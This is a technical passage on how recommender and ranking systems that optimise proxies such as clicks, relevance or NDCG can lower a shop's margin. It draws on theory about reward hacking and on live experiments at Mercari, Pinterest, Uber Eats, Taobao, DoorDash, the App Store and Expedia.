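$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid M\ge m,\;G=g]=m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2}$$

This falls as $g$ rises. In the example, $\beta$ is 4, so among items scoring at least 10, the valuable ones average 14.5 and the worthless ones average 15.

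A high overall correlation between measure and goal gives little protection when tails are heavy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% can do harm, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

They also simulate a recommender whose user comes to prefer whatever it has shown before. The measure underestimates this effect, yet its correlation with the true goal is 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version that scores highest on the measure scores 986 on the true goal, while the best version for that goal scores 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as strong evidence about real systems.

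True click rates lie between 0 and 1, so their tails cannot follow a power law. Heavy tails are more plausible for rewards without a natural ceiling, such as the value of an order. Even then, heavy tails need not do harm, because when the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal among top scorers approaches 1.

A shop is more likely to break the independence assumption than any of the others. Cheap items often draw many clicks and earn little, so the gap between clicks and margin depends on price. In the four-item example, this dependence reverses the correlation without any heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that dependence can also make the expected goal fall without limit if the worst options have the heaviest tails. In a finite catalogue, it can fall only as far as the value of the worst item.

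### How far to push

A team with an imperfect proxy might stop optimising it before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues saw the true reward rise and then fall in about a fifth of their experiments, and they give a rule for when to stop.

They control optimisation pressure by adding a bonus for random behaviour, with weight $w$, and define the pressure as $e^{-w}$. When $w$ is very large, the pressure is near 0 and the agent acts at random. As $w$ falls to 0, the pressure approaches 1 and the agent fully maximises the proxy. For a bandit with one slot, this gives the exponential tilt from equal exposure, with $\lambda=1/w$.

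The proposed explanation for why the true reward rises and then falls is geometric. Average reward is a linear function of how often the agent takes each action, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser first moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower the true reward.

Items B, D and E from the previous section show this in a shop. D gets the most clicks, B earns the most margin, and E is the worst on both. With three items, the possible exposures form a triangle with one item at each corner. Along the steepest path from equal exposure, exposure first moves from E, mostly to D, until E has none, B has 35% and D has 65%. Margin rises from 0.046 to 0.054. The path then follows the edge to D's corner, and margin falls to 0.018.

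The stopping rule needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, where a small angle means close agreement. The optimiser stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy drops below $\sin\theta$ times its steepest possible rate. In the example the angle is about 79 degrees, so the threshold is 0.98 of the steepest rate. The proxy rises at the steepest rate along the first stretch and at 0.46 of it along the edge, so the rule stops the bandit at the turn, where margin peaks.

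The rule prevented the fall in all of their experiments, but it often stopped too early. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. If B and D swapped margins in the three-item example and the team kept the limit of 79 degrees, the bandit would stop at the same place and miss about half of the available gain in margin.

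The geometric result applies to a bandit because its average clicks and average margin are both linear in exposure. Karwowski and colleagues also found milder falls when agents gave less weight to the future, and a standard bandit considers only the immediate response. Thompson sampling and LinUCB do not follow the steepest path, but according to the paper this can only make the rule stop at a worse point, and the rule still gives protection. However, a team can't estimate the angle without some data on margin, and the rule gives no protection if the true angle exceeds the limit. In the four-item example the angle is about 176 degrees, and margin falls from the first step.

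### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that need no stopping rule. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all policies that may act at random, they prove that this is possible only if the proxy or the true reward is constant. (Two rewards that rank every policy identically, such as margin in euros and margin in cents, are a trivial exception.)

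The reason is again linearity. Suppose three lamps have click rates of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 and margins per impression of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.20, so the lamps rank in the same order on both measures. Showing the first lamp 65% of the time and the third 35% gives an average of 0.1175 clicks and 0.135 margin per impression. Showing only the second lamp raises clicks to 0.12 but lowers margin to 0.11.

Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist for finite sets of policies. If the shop could only choose one lamp and always show it, clicks would be an unhackable proxy for margin. A bandit that explores at random falls outside this exception. A deterministic ranker can too, because its results average over queries. With three equally common queries for such lamps, showing the first lamp on two of them and the third lamp on the other gives the same kind of mixture as random exploration.

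This standard is stricter than most shops need. A click bandit that kept learning would move past the second lamp to the third, where margin is highest. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a shop, the reference would be the old ranking. If that ranking gave items equal exposure, clicks are an unhackable proxy for margin on the lamps but a hackable one on items B, D and E. For those three items, clicks and margin start with a correlation of 0.18, yet the bandit ends with less margin than it started with.

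### Optimising against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on Laidlaw's definition. They assume that the true reward is hidden but has a known correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy. They then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across all rewards that fit this description.

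Let $z$ be the click rate, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the old ranking $\pi_0$, and let $\sigma_m$ be the standard deviation of margin. In ranking terms, their bound on the change in margin is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[m]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[m]\;\ge\;\sigma_m\Bigl(\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]^2}\Bigr)$$

where $\chi^2=\sum_a \pi(a)^2/\pi_0(a)-1$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The first term rewards extra clicks in proportion to the correlation. The second is a penalty for changes in exposure that differences in click rate don't account for. It is zero when each item's exposure changes, relative to its old exposure, in exact proportion to how far its click rate is from the average. The covariance rule then gives the change in margin exactly.

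For items B, D and E, the best policy under this criterion gives 35% of exposure to B and 65% to D, and early stopping ends at the same split. For D alone, the bound allows a loss of 0.028 per impression, which is what the shop would actually lose.

Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on five tasks, including simulated traffic control, simulated glucose monitoring and training a language model from feedback. It achieved better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which in a shop might be clicks, price and delivery time. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features that were absent from training.

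$\chi^2$ is easier to calculate for a ranking bandit than for the systems they tested, where they had to train a separate network to estimate how far each policy had moved. A shop that logs its display probabilities can compute it directly. However, the guarantee covers only items that the old ranking sometimes showed. The method has no data on an item that was never shown, so it puts no limit on how bad that item's margin could be.

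The correlation is harder to obtain. Liu, Sun and Zheng report that there is no principled way to choose it when the true reward is unknown, and they searched over several values for each task. If a team wrongly assumed a correlation of 0.5 in the four-item example, the method would give A, B, C and D about 0%, 13%, 33% and 53% of exposure. Margin would fall from 870 to 456 per 10,000 impressions, because the actual correlation there is close to −1.

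## What live experiments and hotel data have measured

The most direct test of the covariance rule would run a click bandit in a shop and record prices and margin while it learns. The closest experiments took place at Mercari, Uber Eats, Pinterest, Taobao, DoorDash and Apple's App Store, and on a large e-commerce platform that eBay researchers studied. Each team changed what a ranking system optimized, then measured downloads, purchases or revenue in a live test. None combined a bandit, a reward based only on clicks or relevance, and margin data.

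| Where | Kind of system | What the change aimed at | Outcome beyond clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercari, home feed | Supervised ranker | Taps, later a mix of actions | Transactions per user |
| Platform studied by eBay researchers | Supervised ranker | Clicks or purchases | Purchases, revenue |
| Pinterest, ads | Reinforcement learner, close to a contextual bandit | Clicks, revenue or both | Ad revenue, conversions |
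| Uber Eats, home page | Supervised models in a weighted sum; a bandit in offline tests only | One to four objectives | Order value, revenue |
| Taobao, search | Language model trained on relevance labels | Judged relevance | Transactions, GMV |
| DoorDash, search | Supervised ranker | Relevance and engagement | Conversion, order value |
| App Store, search | Supervised ranker | Relevance and engagement | Downloads |
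| Expedia, hotels | Estimated model of demand, used in simulations | Sales, revenue or welfare | All three, simulated |

A supervised ranker stays fixed until engineers retrain it. A live test of one trained on clicks can show whether purchases rise or fall with clicks, but it provides little evidence about the effects of exploration or continued learning.

### More taps and fewer purchases

Mercari tested three rerankers, each against a feed that kept the order set by the retrieval model. Watanabe and colleagues measured the share of sessions with at least one tap, transactions per user and the share of users who bought something. They counted a purchase only if this part of the home feed had first led the buyer to the item.

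The Round 1 reranker was a small neural network that predicted taps from numerical descriptions of the user and the item and from the age of the listing. In a two-week test with about 2.1 million users in each arm, it raised the tap rate by 5.1% and cut transactions per user by 12.6%.

The team suspected that the network had too little information about the items to distinguish attractive ones from ones that people would buy. For Round 2, they added descriptions of each item's image and text. On stored data, the best version put a tapped item first 25.2% of the time, up from 23.4%. In a live test with about 2.9 million users per arm, taps rose by 9.2% but transactions fell by 18.6%. Mercari deployed neither model.

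| Test | Tap rate | Transactions per user | Share of users who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: trained on taps | +5.1% | −12.6% | −11.5% |
| Round 2: trained on taps, more features | +9.2% | −18.6% | −15.5% |
| Round 3: trained on graded actions | +17.6% | +19.2% | +21.0% |

For each 1% gain in taps, transactions fell by about 2.5% in Round 1 and 2.0% in Round 2. We would expect this if taps and purchases are negatively related among a user's candidates, because a better predictor of taps would then shift exposure further toward candidates the user is less likely to buy.

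Most of the loss came after users liked an item. Users spent about as long looking at items as before and liked them about as often. But of the users who liked an item, 2.99% started a purchase under the Round 1 model, compared with 3.69% in the control group.

The rerankers also changed which items people saw. In Round 1, items priced at ¥10,000 or more got 35% more exposure, and items in "bad" condition got 48% more. The items shown also had a 10% lower record of selling within a week of listing. In Round 2, exposure of expensive and bad-condition items rose less, by 18% and 37%, but purchases fell further, so price and condition can't fully explain the loss.

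Clicks favoured cheaper items in the four-item example and on Expedia, but more expensive ones on Mercari's home feed. This is probably because many people browse a home feed out of curiosity and will tap on an expensive handbag they don't plan to buy. Similar rewards can therefore shift rankings towards cheaper or more expensive items, depending on the setting.

Watanabe and colleagues report neither GMV nor margin. If the items sold were more expensive on average, GMV fell by less than the number of items sold. The average price would have had to rise by about 14% in Round 1, or 23% in Round 2, to keep GMV level. Some buyers may also have found their items through other parts of the app, in which case Mercari as a whole lost fewer sales than this component did.

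Ebrahimzadeh, Monga and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Policy Learning via Marketplace Expected Value Estimation From Observational Data*, found a similar conflict in product search. They trained one ranker on sessions with at least one click and another on sessions with at least one purchase. In a live comparison, the click ranker produced over 3% more sessions with a click and over 2% fewer sessions with a purchase than the purchase ranker. Total revenue was about the same.

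Revenue held up because most of the lost purchases were cheap items, which shoppers usually find without much browsing. The click ranker did better when people looked at many items before making an expensive purchase. If revenue was exactly level while purchasing sessions fell by 2%, each purchasing session brought in about 2% more. The effect on profit would depend on whether the platform keeps a larger share of expensive sales or of cheap ones, and the test did not measure that share.

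The two rankers differed in how they assigned credit as well as in their goal. The click ranker credited only the last search before a click. The purchase ranker spread credit equally over every search in the session that had retrieved the purchased item, even if the shopper never saw it there. This may explain some of the difference in purchases.

Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues also used logged data to estimate how blends of the two rankers would perform. As the click ranker's share grew, expected clicks rose and levelled off, and then expected purchases dropped sharply. Expected revenue followed a convex curve, so a blend was expected to earn less than the weighted average of the two pure rankers. Since those two earned about the same in the live test, a blend could earn less than either. They warn that such estimates can be badly biased when a new policy differs a lot from the one that produced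 the log.

### Mercari's graded reward

For Round 3, Mercari kept the neural network but changed what it learned. Each item that a user saw received a grade for the furthest step the user took with it:

- 4 for a purchase within seven days
- 3 for a like, or for using the recommendations on the item's page
- 2 for opening the full description
- 1 for a tap followed by at least three seconds on the page
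- 0 for anything less

A tap followed by a quick exit therefore counted for nothing. The network learned from these grades through LambdaRank, a method that compares pairs of items from the same session. If $s_i$ is the network's score for item $i$ and $r(i)$ is its grade, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{r(i)>r(j)}\bigl|\Delta\mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}\bigr|\,\log\bigl(1+e^{-\sigma(s_i-s_j)}\bigr)$$

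where $\sigma$ is a constant that sets the scale. The logarithm is large when the item with the lower grade has the higher score. The factor in front is the change in NDCG from swapping the two items, so training concentrates on the mistakes that matter most for the ranking. Under the NDCG formula given earlier, a purchase has a gain of 15 and a three-second view a gain of 1, so placing a bought item too low is an expensive mistake.

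This model raised transactions by 19.2% and taps by 17.6%, a bigger gain in taps than either model trained on taps alone had achieved. Mercari put it into production.

However, the company had also upgraded its retrieval model before Round 3. Both arms used the upgrade, so the comparison within that round is fair, but the three rounds had different baselines. The old model was trained on sequences of purchases, while the new one was also trained on views and likes. The feed without a reranker may therefore have been less effective at selling in Round 3 than in the first two rounds, leaving the new reranker more room to improve sales. Round 3 also used three weeks of training data instead of one, and included all the items that users saw rather than only the top four.

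Watanabe and colleagues trained three models on the same data and features to separate the effect of the objective from the effects of these changes. They scored each model by NDCG over the first ten positions, using three definitions of a good item.

| Model trained on | NDCG for taps | NDCG for purchases | NDCG for grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.731 |
| Purchases | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.685 |
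| Grades | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

The graded model beat the tap model in every column, and it closed a little under half of the gap in purchase NDCG between the tap model and the purchase model. This is good evidence that the objective made a difference. We can't tell from it how much of the 19.2% rise in transactions came from the objective, because a gain in NDCG can't be converted into a number of sales. The grades and LambdaRank were also introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown.

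Mercari never ran a live test of the model trained only on purchases, so it is unknown whether that model would have led to more sales. Watanabe and colleagues preferred the graded model because the feed is also meant to encourage browsing and because purchases are rare in the training data.

### One system under different rewards

Pinterest's experiment comes nearest to a live bandit test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, kept the same system and changed only its reward. The system doesn't rank ads directly. For each request, it chooses the weights in the formula that does:

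$$U=\mathbf{1}\{R\ge b\}\Bigl(R+\sum_i w_i\,p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the expected revenue from showing an ad, which for most ads is the bid multiplied by the probability of the action the advertiser pays for. Each $p_i$ is the probability of a user action, such as a click, a click that lasts more than 30 seconds, or a conversion such as a purchase. The system picks the weights $w_i$ and the minimum revenue $b$ from 1,000 possible combinations.

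The policy learns by REINFORCE, a method that makes a past choice more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Yang and colleagues used only the immediate reward, so each request involves one context, one choice and one reward, as in a contextual bandit. The live policy takes the choice with the highest predicted probability and, unlike LinUCB or Thompson sampling, does not explore. It learns from a separate slice of at most 0.5% of requests, where Pinterest sets the weights at random.

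The team compared three rewards with Pinterest's hand-tuned weights. The table shows the changes in the traffic that the new policy handled.

| Reward | Ad revenue | Click rate | Rate of long clicks | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus user actions, tailored to the type of ad campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus clicks and long clicks | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

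Adding clicks to the reward in the same way for every campaign raised clicks by 11% and reduced revenue by 1.3%. Rewarding revenue alone raised revenue slightly, but long clicks and conversions fell. The reward with clicks added still included revenue, so the experiment does not show how much rewarding clicks alone would reduce revenue.

The loss of engagement under the revenue reward is clearer than the gain in revenue. Yang and colleagues report the −0.16% change in revenue as statistically insignificant, and a 0.23% gain on the same traffic may not be significant either. The fall in conversions is surprising because many advertisers pay for conversions. Perhaps the policy lowered the weights on user actions, which gave high bids more influence on the ranking.

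For ads that aim at conversions, the results also depended on which user actions the reward counted. A reward that counted conversions and other user actions raised revenue by 1.20% and clicks by 10.11%, but conversions fell by 1.09%. When conversions were the only user action in the reward, they rose by 0.28%, but revenue rose by only 0.17%. For people who had often clicked in the past, the policy put more weight on clicks and less on conversions, and it allowed ads with lower expected revenue.

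*Recommending for a Multi-Sided Marketplace* (Wang, Tao and Zhang, 2024) describes MOHR, a ranker built for the Uber Eats home page. MOHR uses supervised models to predict several outcomes and adds up the predictions with fixed weights, so it is not a bandit. For comparison, Wang, Tao and Zhang also tested a bandit, LinUCB, with three different rewards, but only offline, as the paper's *Online Appendix* describes.

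LinUCB could not be run live, so the evaluation used logs from the 3% of sessions in which Uber Eats had ranked restaurants at random. The method, offline replay, keeps only the sessions in which the random ranking matched what the algorithm would have chosen. About 140,000 sessions remained.

When LinUCB was rewarded for conversion (whether the customer orders), it reached between 50% and 93% of MOHR's results on conversion and basket value (the amount a customer spends on an order). Rewarding basket value instead improved basket value slightly, and rewarding the exploration of restaurants improved exploration slightly.

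LinUCB's weaker results are little evidence of the danger of a single reward, because LinUCB used only 12 features in a linear model, while MOHR used many more in a flexible one. LinUCB's uncertainty bonus was also no substitute for a business objective. When the bonus was set high, LinUCB explored restaurants more than MOHR did, but conversion fell by 40%.

A live test at Uber Eats gives a fairer comparison of one objective with several. The app's home page mixes single restaurants with scrollable rows of them, and Wang and colleagues developed a way to rank the two together. They tested it once with conversion as the only objective and once with four: conversion, basket value, customer retention and exposure for new restaurants.

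| Ranker | Conversion | Basket value per order | Retention | Estimated extra revenue per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion only | +1.5% | No significant change | No significant change | $1.1 million |
| Four objectives | +0.5% | +0.5% | +0.7% | $1.5 million |

The conversion ranker had the better conversion score but earned less. A ranker with a smaller gain in conversion could have earned an additional $0.4 million a week. None of the conversion ranker's results had fallen, so a manager who saw only that arm would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

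### Too much weight on basket value

If a reward for clicks or relevance can miss revenue, a team might simply reward spending instead. Uber Eats tried several strengths of this in live tests. In MOHR, a restaurant's score is

$$\text{score}=c\,(1+\lambda_r\,r+\lambda_b\,b)+\lambda_e\,e$$

where $c$ is the predicted chance of an order, $r$ the chance that a customer who orders will come back, $b$ the predicted basket value and $e$ the value of exploring the restaurant. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each objective counts. For basket value, the company settled on $\lambda_b=0.002$.

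Raising $\lambda_b$ from 0 to 0.01 increased the actual basket value by 2.2% and lowered conversion by 0.8%. Customers placed bigger orders but ordered less often. According to the *Online Appendix*, the total value of orders per session did not differ detectably between weights in this range, and varied by no more than 0.5%. (The two percentages on their own would imply a gain of about 1.4%, so the figures do not quite fit together.)

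At $\lambda_b=0.1$, basket value dominated the score, and the home page filled with expensive restaurants. Yet customers spent 0.4% less per order than with no weight on basket value. Conversion hardly changed, but use of the search tab rose by 2.1%, customers ordered from restaurants 3.8% further down the page, and 2.7% fewer new customers came back.

In this live experiment, the score rose while the outcome it stands for fell. Expected spending at the restaurants shown went up, but customers looked for cheaper ones. Many used the search tab, which ranked restaurants by conversion alone, so their orders were about as large as they would have been without the new weight. The authors suggest that conversion did not fall because hungry people will order something even from a poor page.

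Wang and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of trust. To test this, they simulated 300 customers and 500 restaurants and added a rule that customers leave the home page if its top ten restaurants all come from the most expensive fifth. Basket value fell only when the rule was in place. This shows that the explanation could work, but they built in the assumption that customers leave when they see only expensive restaurants. Real customers may instead have skipped restaurants they could not afford. The drop in returning new customers is better evidence for a loss of trust, since it suggests that the page did harm beyond a single visit.

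Offline replay had predicted a large rise in basket value at this weight, but the random rankings it used almost never contained a page of only expensive restaurants. In the *Online Appendix*'s example with 300 restaurants, the chance that a random top 20 comes entirely from the 30 most expensive is about $4\times10^{-24}$. The log could therefore show how customers respond to an expensive restaurant among others, but not to a whole page of them.

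### Judged relevance and the value of sales

Three search teams have tried to improve relevance as measured by a judge's assessment of how well results match a query, rather than by clicks. *TaoSR1* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large language model trained at Taobao to sort products into four levels, from irrelevant to excellent. Part of the training used reinforcement learning, but the model is not a bandit because its reward came from agreement with relevance labels, not from shoppers' responses.

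Human judges compared the first ten results for 2,000 queries under the old and new systems. On four kinds of difficult query, the share of results they rated excellent or related rose by 3.7 to 10.7 percentage points. In a live test, views of product pages rose by 2.43% and transactions by 0.82%, while gross merchandise value (GMV) fell by 0.29%. Dong and colleagues describe the business results as "essentially on par" with the old system, but give no significance figures for them.

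At face value, the figures mean that the average transaction was worth about 1.1% less. The queries that improved most were from shoppers looking for an alternative to a luxury brand, which may explain the drop. The old system tended to answer "Miumiu alternative" with genuine Miu Miu products because the words matched, but a better answer is usually a cheaper product. This explanation is a guess, because such queries are a small part of the traffic and the paper gives GMV only in total. If it is right, the drop came from showing shoppers what they had asked for rather than from clickbait.

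DoorDash, an American delivery company, raised sales along with relevance. In *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) added a relevance prediction to a supervised ranker that already predicted clicks, basket additions and purchases. The relevance labels came from a language model the team trained on about 600,000 human judgements. The model's labels matched human labels on 89% of query-item pairs that were not in its training data.

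In a three-week live test, conversion rose by 1.10% and the total value of orders by 0.50%, both statistically significant increases. Here, too, the number of purchases grew faster than their value. If the two arms had equal traffic, the average order was worth about 0.6% less. Total sales still rose, but the effect of smaller orders on margin is unknown.

Relevance NDCG rose from 0.812 to 0.962 on stored data, but this gain is less certain than it looks because the same language model supplied the labels for both training and measurement. The old ranker also had no relevance score, so the team judged it by its predicted click rate.

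A version of the DoorDash ranker that learned to predict relevance but left the prediction out of its final score reached only 0.823. Learning to predict relevance had almost no effect on the order of the results because the prediction was not used to rank them. The same would presumably apply to a shop whose ranker predicts margin but leaves it out of the score.

Apple's App Store provides weaker evidence that relevance and sales rise together. In *Scaling Search Relevance*, Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026) added millions of relevance labels from a language model to the training data of a supervised ranker. In a worldwide live test, the share of searches that led to a download rose by 0.24%. The gains were largest on rare queries, which have too few clicks to learn from.

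On stored data, however, the match between text and query barely improved, with NDCG for the first result rising from 0.867 to 0.868. The measure based on clicks and downloads rose more, from 0.646 to 0.652. Many apps are free, so a download is not necessarily a sale, and the reported results did not include revenue.

DoorDash and the App Store both combined relevance with predictions or records of what users do. Their results support adding relevance to a ranker that already optimises for engagement, but do not show that a ranker could maximise relevance alone without losing sales.

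### Hotel rankings that improve several outcomes

Researchers can use the Expedia data to simulate many rankings that no live test has tried. In Greminger's simulations, rankings designed for sales, revenue or consumer welfare each improved all three, even though these objectives can conflict.

The method uses the search model described earlier, in which the list drives clicks and the hotel's own page also affects bookings. Each click takes effort. The researcher finds the preferences and effort per click that best reproduce the clicks and bookings in the data, then reorders the hotels and calculates what such users would do. Consumer welfare is the value users get from the hotels they book, minus the price and the effort of searching.

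In Expedia's random rankings, a hotel's position is unrelated to its quality, so researchers can estimate the effect of each separately.

Objectives can conflict even when two different rankings both improve on the old one. As a made-up example, suppose only one hotel fits on the screen and 100 people see it.

| Hotel | Bookings | Price | Revenue | Total benefit to guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown now | 2 | 100 | 200 | 20 |
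| Best for guests | 5 | 80 | 400 | 100 |
| Best for revenue | 3.5 | 140 | 490 | 42 |

Switching from one of the last two hotels to the other raises revenue by 90 but lowers the benefit to guests by 58. Either hotel is better than the current choice on both measures. The ranking can no longer improve both at once after it has dropped its worst choices, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which maximising profit reduced consumer welfare.

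Wang and colleagues also found that adding small weights for basket value, retention and new restaurants to the old Uber Eats ranker improved all three without a detectable loss of conversion, in tests large enough to detect a change of 0.15%. They explain that the trade-off is almost flat near the ranking that is best for conversion, so a small move away from that ranking lowers conversion very little and can improve the other objectives a good deal.

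A click bandit might not produce the same gains, because the simulated hotel rankings and MOHR both used predictions of the outcomes they were meant to improve.

Simulated gains also depend on the model's assumptions. Researchers cannot observe consumer welfare directly, so they calculate it from assumed preferences and search costs. Simulations usually hold prices fixed, but hotels might raise their prices after moving up the ranking. Booking revenue can stand in for the platform's margin only if the platform keeps the same share of every booking.

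Models of this kind also usually assume that people judge each hotel independently of the others. The *Online Appendix* describes the same assumption throughout research on recommender systems, and attributes the failure to foresee what happened at Uber Eats to it. A hotel ranking that looks good in simulation could fail in the same way if it filled the first page with hotels that most visitors cannot afford.

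## Why the score itself does not show the loss

At Mercari, the tap rate alone did not show that the tap-trained rerankers were reducing purchases. A team that watches only the bandit's own score will miss such a loss, and an ordinary A/B test can fail to detect it even when it measures margin.

### Same clicks, same regret, different margins

Engineers often judge a bandit by its learning curve, which plots average reward over time, and by its regret. Regret is the reward the bandit gives up by not choosing the best arm every time. In the notation used earlier, the definition in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) is

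$$\bar R(T)=\sum_a (r^*-r(a))\,N_a(T)$$

where $r^*$ is the highest expected reward of any arm and $N_a(T)$ is the number of times the bandit has chosen arm $a$ in $T$ trials. In the four-item example, D has the highest click rate, so each impression of A, B or C costs 0.08, 0.06 or 0.03 clicks. Equal exposure has a regret of 425 clicks per 10,000 impressions, and showing D alone has none.

Suppose two shops stock these four items at the same prices but pay their suppliers different amounts. The first shop keeps 15, 10, 5 and 2 on orders of A, B, C and D respectively, as before. The second keeps 2, 5, 10 and 15, perhaps because D is its own brand. Shoppers can't see what a shop pays its suppliers, so they click and buy the same way in both.

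| Per 10,000 impressions | Equal exposure | D alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, both shops | 1,375 | 1,800 |
| Regret in clicks, both shops | 425 | 0 |
| Revenue, both shops | 4,350 | 1,800 |
| Margin, first shop | 870 | 180 |
| Margin, second shop | 838 | 1,350 |

The two bandits have identical expected learning curves. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) explains that the algorithm and the reward distributions together determine the probability of every possible sequence of choices and rewards. Both bandits start with no data, so they make their first choice with the same probabilities. Their click rates are also the same, so the first response and every later choice and response have the same probabilities too, regardless of margin.

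No analysis of the clicks can therefore show the owners which shop is losing money. Prices and revenue can't either, because they are also the same in both shops. Revenue falls by 59% in each, but margin falls by 79% in the first and rises by 61% in the second, a difference the owners can see only if they know their costs.

If a better algorithm lets the bandit switch 5,000 impressions sooner from equal exposure to D, regret falls by about 212 clicks, but the first shop loses another 345 of margin.

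### Ties in NDCG

NDCG has the same problem because it depends only on relevance labels and positions. Suppose two kettles are labeled 2 and a toaster is labeled 1. With the kettles in the first two positions and the toaster third, DCG is $3+3/1.585+1/2=5.393$ whichever kettle comes first. No order gives a higher DCG, so NDCG is 1 either way.

Suppose the shop earns a margin of 12 on one kettle and 3 on the other, and 1% of the shoppers who look at either kettle buy it. If everyone looks at the kettle in first place and 60% look at the one in second, 10,000 page views bring in a total margin of 1,380 when the more profitable kettle is first. Swapping the kettles lowers the total to 1,020, a 26% drop, while NDCG remains 1.

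Popular queries can have many such ties. If 30 items have the top label and the team computes NDCG over the first eight places, any eight of them in any order get a perfect score. That makes about 236 billion different pages, and their margins may differ widely. Finer labels would leave fewer ties, but NDCG would then be higher for a page that put a slightly more relevant kettle first, however much margin the shop lost.

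Averaging over queries also hides losses. NDCG divides each query's DCG by the best possible DCG for that query, which puts all queries on the same scale, so a search for socks counts as much as a search for coats. If a new ranker raises NDCG by 0.05 on "socks" and lowers it by 0.05 on "coats", and the two queries are equally common, the average stays the same. The shop may still lose money, because a lost coat sale costs it more than a lost sock sale.

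### Margin is noisier than clicks

A team could measure margin directly in an A/B test, but it would need far more traffic than for clicks. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the usual rule of thumb for the number of observations in each arm:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome and $\delta$ is the difference the team wants to detect. With this many observations, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

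For the four-item example under equal exposure, and treating impressions as independent, the rule gives these numbers for a 5% change:

| Outcome | Mean per impression | Standard deviation | Impressions per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.1375 | 0.344 | 40,000 |
| Orders | 0.0108 | 0.103 | 590,000 |
| Margin | 0.0870 | 0.969 | 790,000 |

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 2.5 for clicks and 11.1 for margin. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2016) shows that the required sample size grows with the square of this number, so margin needs about 20 times as many impressions as clicks do. Most of the difference arises because orders are rare, and the rest because some orders bring in 15 and others only 2.

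A test with 40,000 impressions per arm would therefore measure margin with a 95% interval of about ±15%. If margin fell by 5%, the test would find a statistically significant change only about one time in ten. A report of "no significant change in margin" from such a test is weak evidence that margin held steady, because an estimate of −4% would be compatible with a true fall of 19%.

Noise of this size can hide the early part of the fall, though not the eventual loss of 79%. The team is most likely to be deciding whether to keep the bandit during that early part. At $\lambda=10$, where margin has already dropped by 18%, about one test in three would still miss the drop.

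Smaller effects also matter to a large business. Microsoft's Bing search team (2013) wrote that it was not uncommon for an experiment to change revenue by 1% unintentionally. Detecting a 1% change takes 25 times as many observations as detecting a 5% change. For margin in the example, that is about 20 million impressions per arm.

All of these figures are optimistic, because each shopper sees many impressions and responds to them in similar ways. In a toy example from Zhou and colleagues, a company assigns users to the arms but measures the share of sessions that end in a purchase. The usual formula gives 1,440 sessions per arm, while a formula that allows for the similarity between one user's sessions gives 3,986. In one real test at Apple, a planned week became four weeks.

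Running a test for longer does not always make its estimates more precise. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) reports that for several of Bing's key metrics, the confidence interval around the percentage change did not narrow over time, even though more users kept entering the test.

### Returns and repeat custom arrive late

The bandit receives a click within seconds, but the shop may not receive a return until weeks later. Suppose a shop has one slot and two dresses, a red one with a click rate of 0.12 and a blue one with a click rate of 0.10. For either dress, one click in ten leads to an order, and each order brings a margin of 10. Customers return 40% of the red dresses and 10% of the blue ones, and each return cancels the margin and costs another 5 in handling.

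After returns, an average order is worth 4 for the red dress and 8.5 for the blue dress, which works out to 0.048 and 0.085 per impression. With 1,000 impressions a day, Thompson sampling would typically favour the red dress heavily within a week. If the first returns arrive after 30 days, the red dress could by then have had nearly all of the 30,000 impressions. Showing only the red dress for those 30 days would earn 1,440 after returns, compared with 2,550 for the blue dress.

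Margin recorded at the time of the order would also have been misleading. It would have been 3,600 for the red dress and 3,000 for the blue one, so a team checking margin every day would have seen the bandit increase it.

By the time the returns arrive, the shop will have few orders of the blue dress to compare them with. It may also have sold out of the red dress, or the season may have ended.

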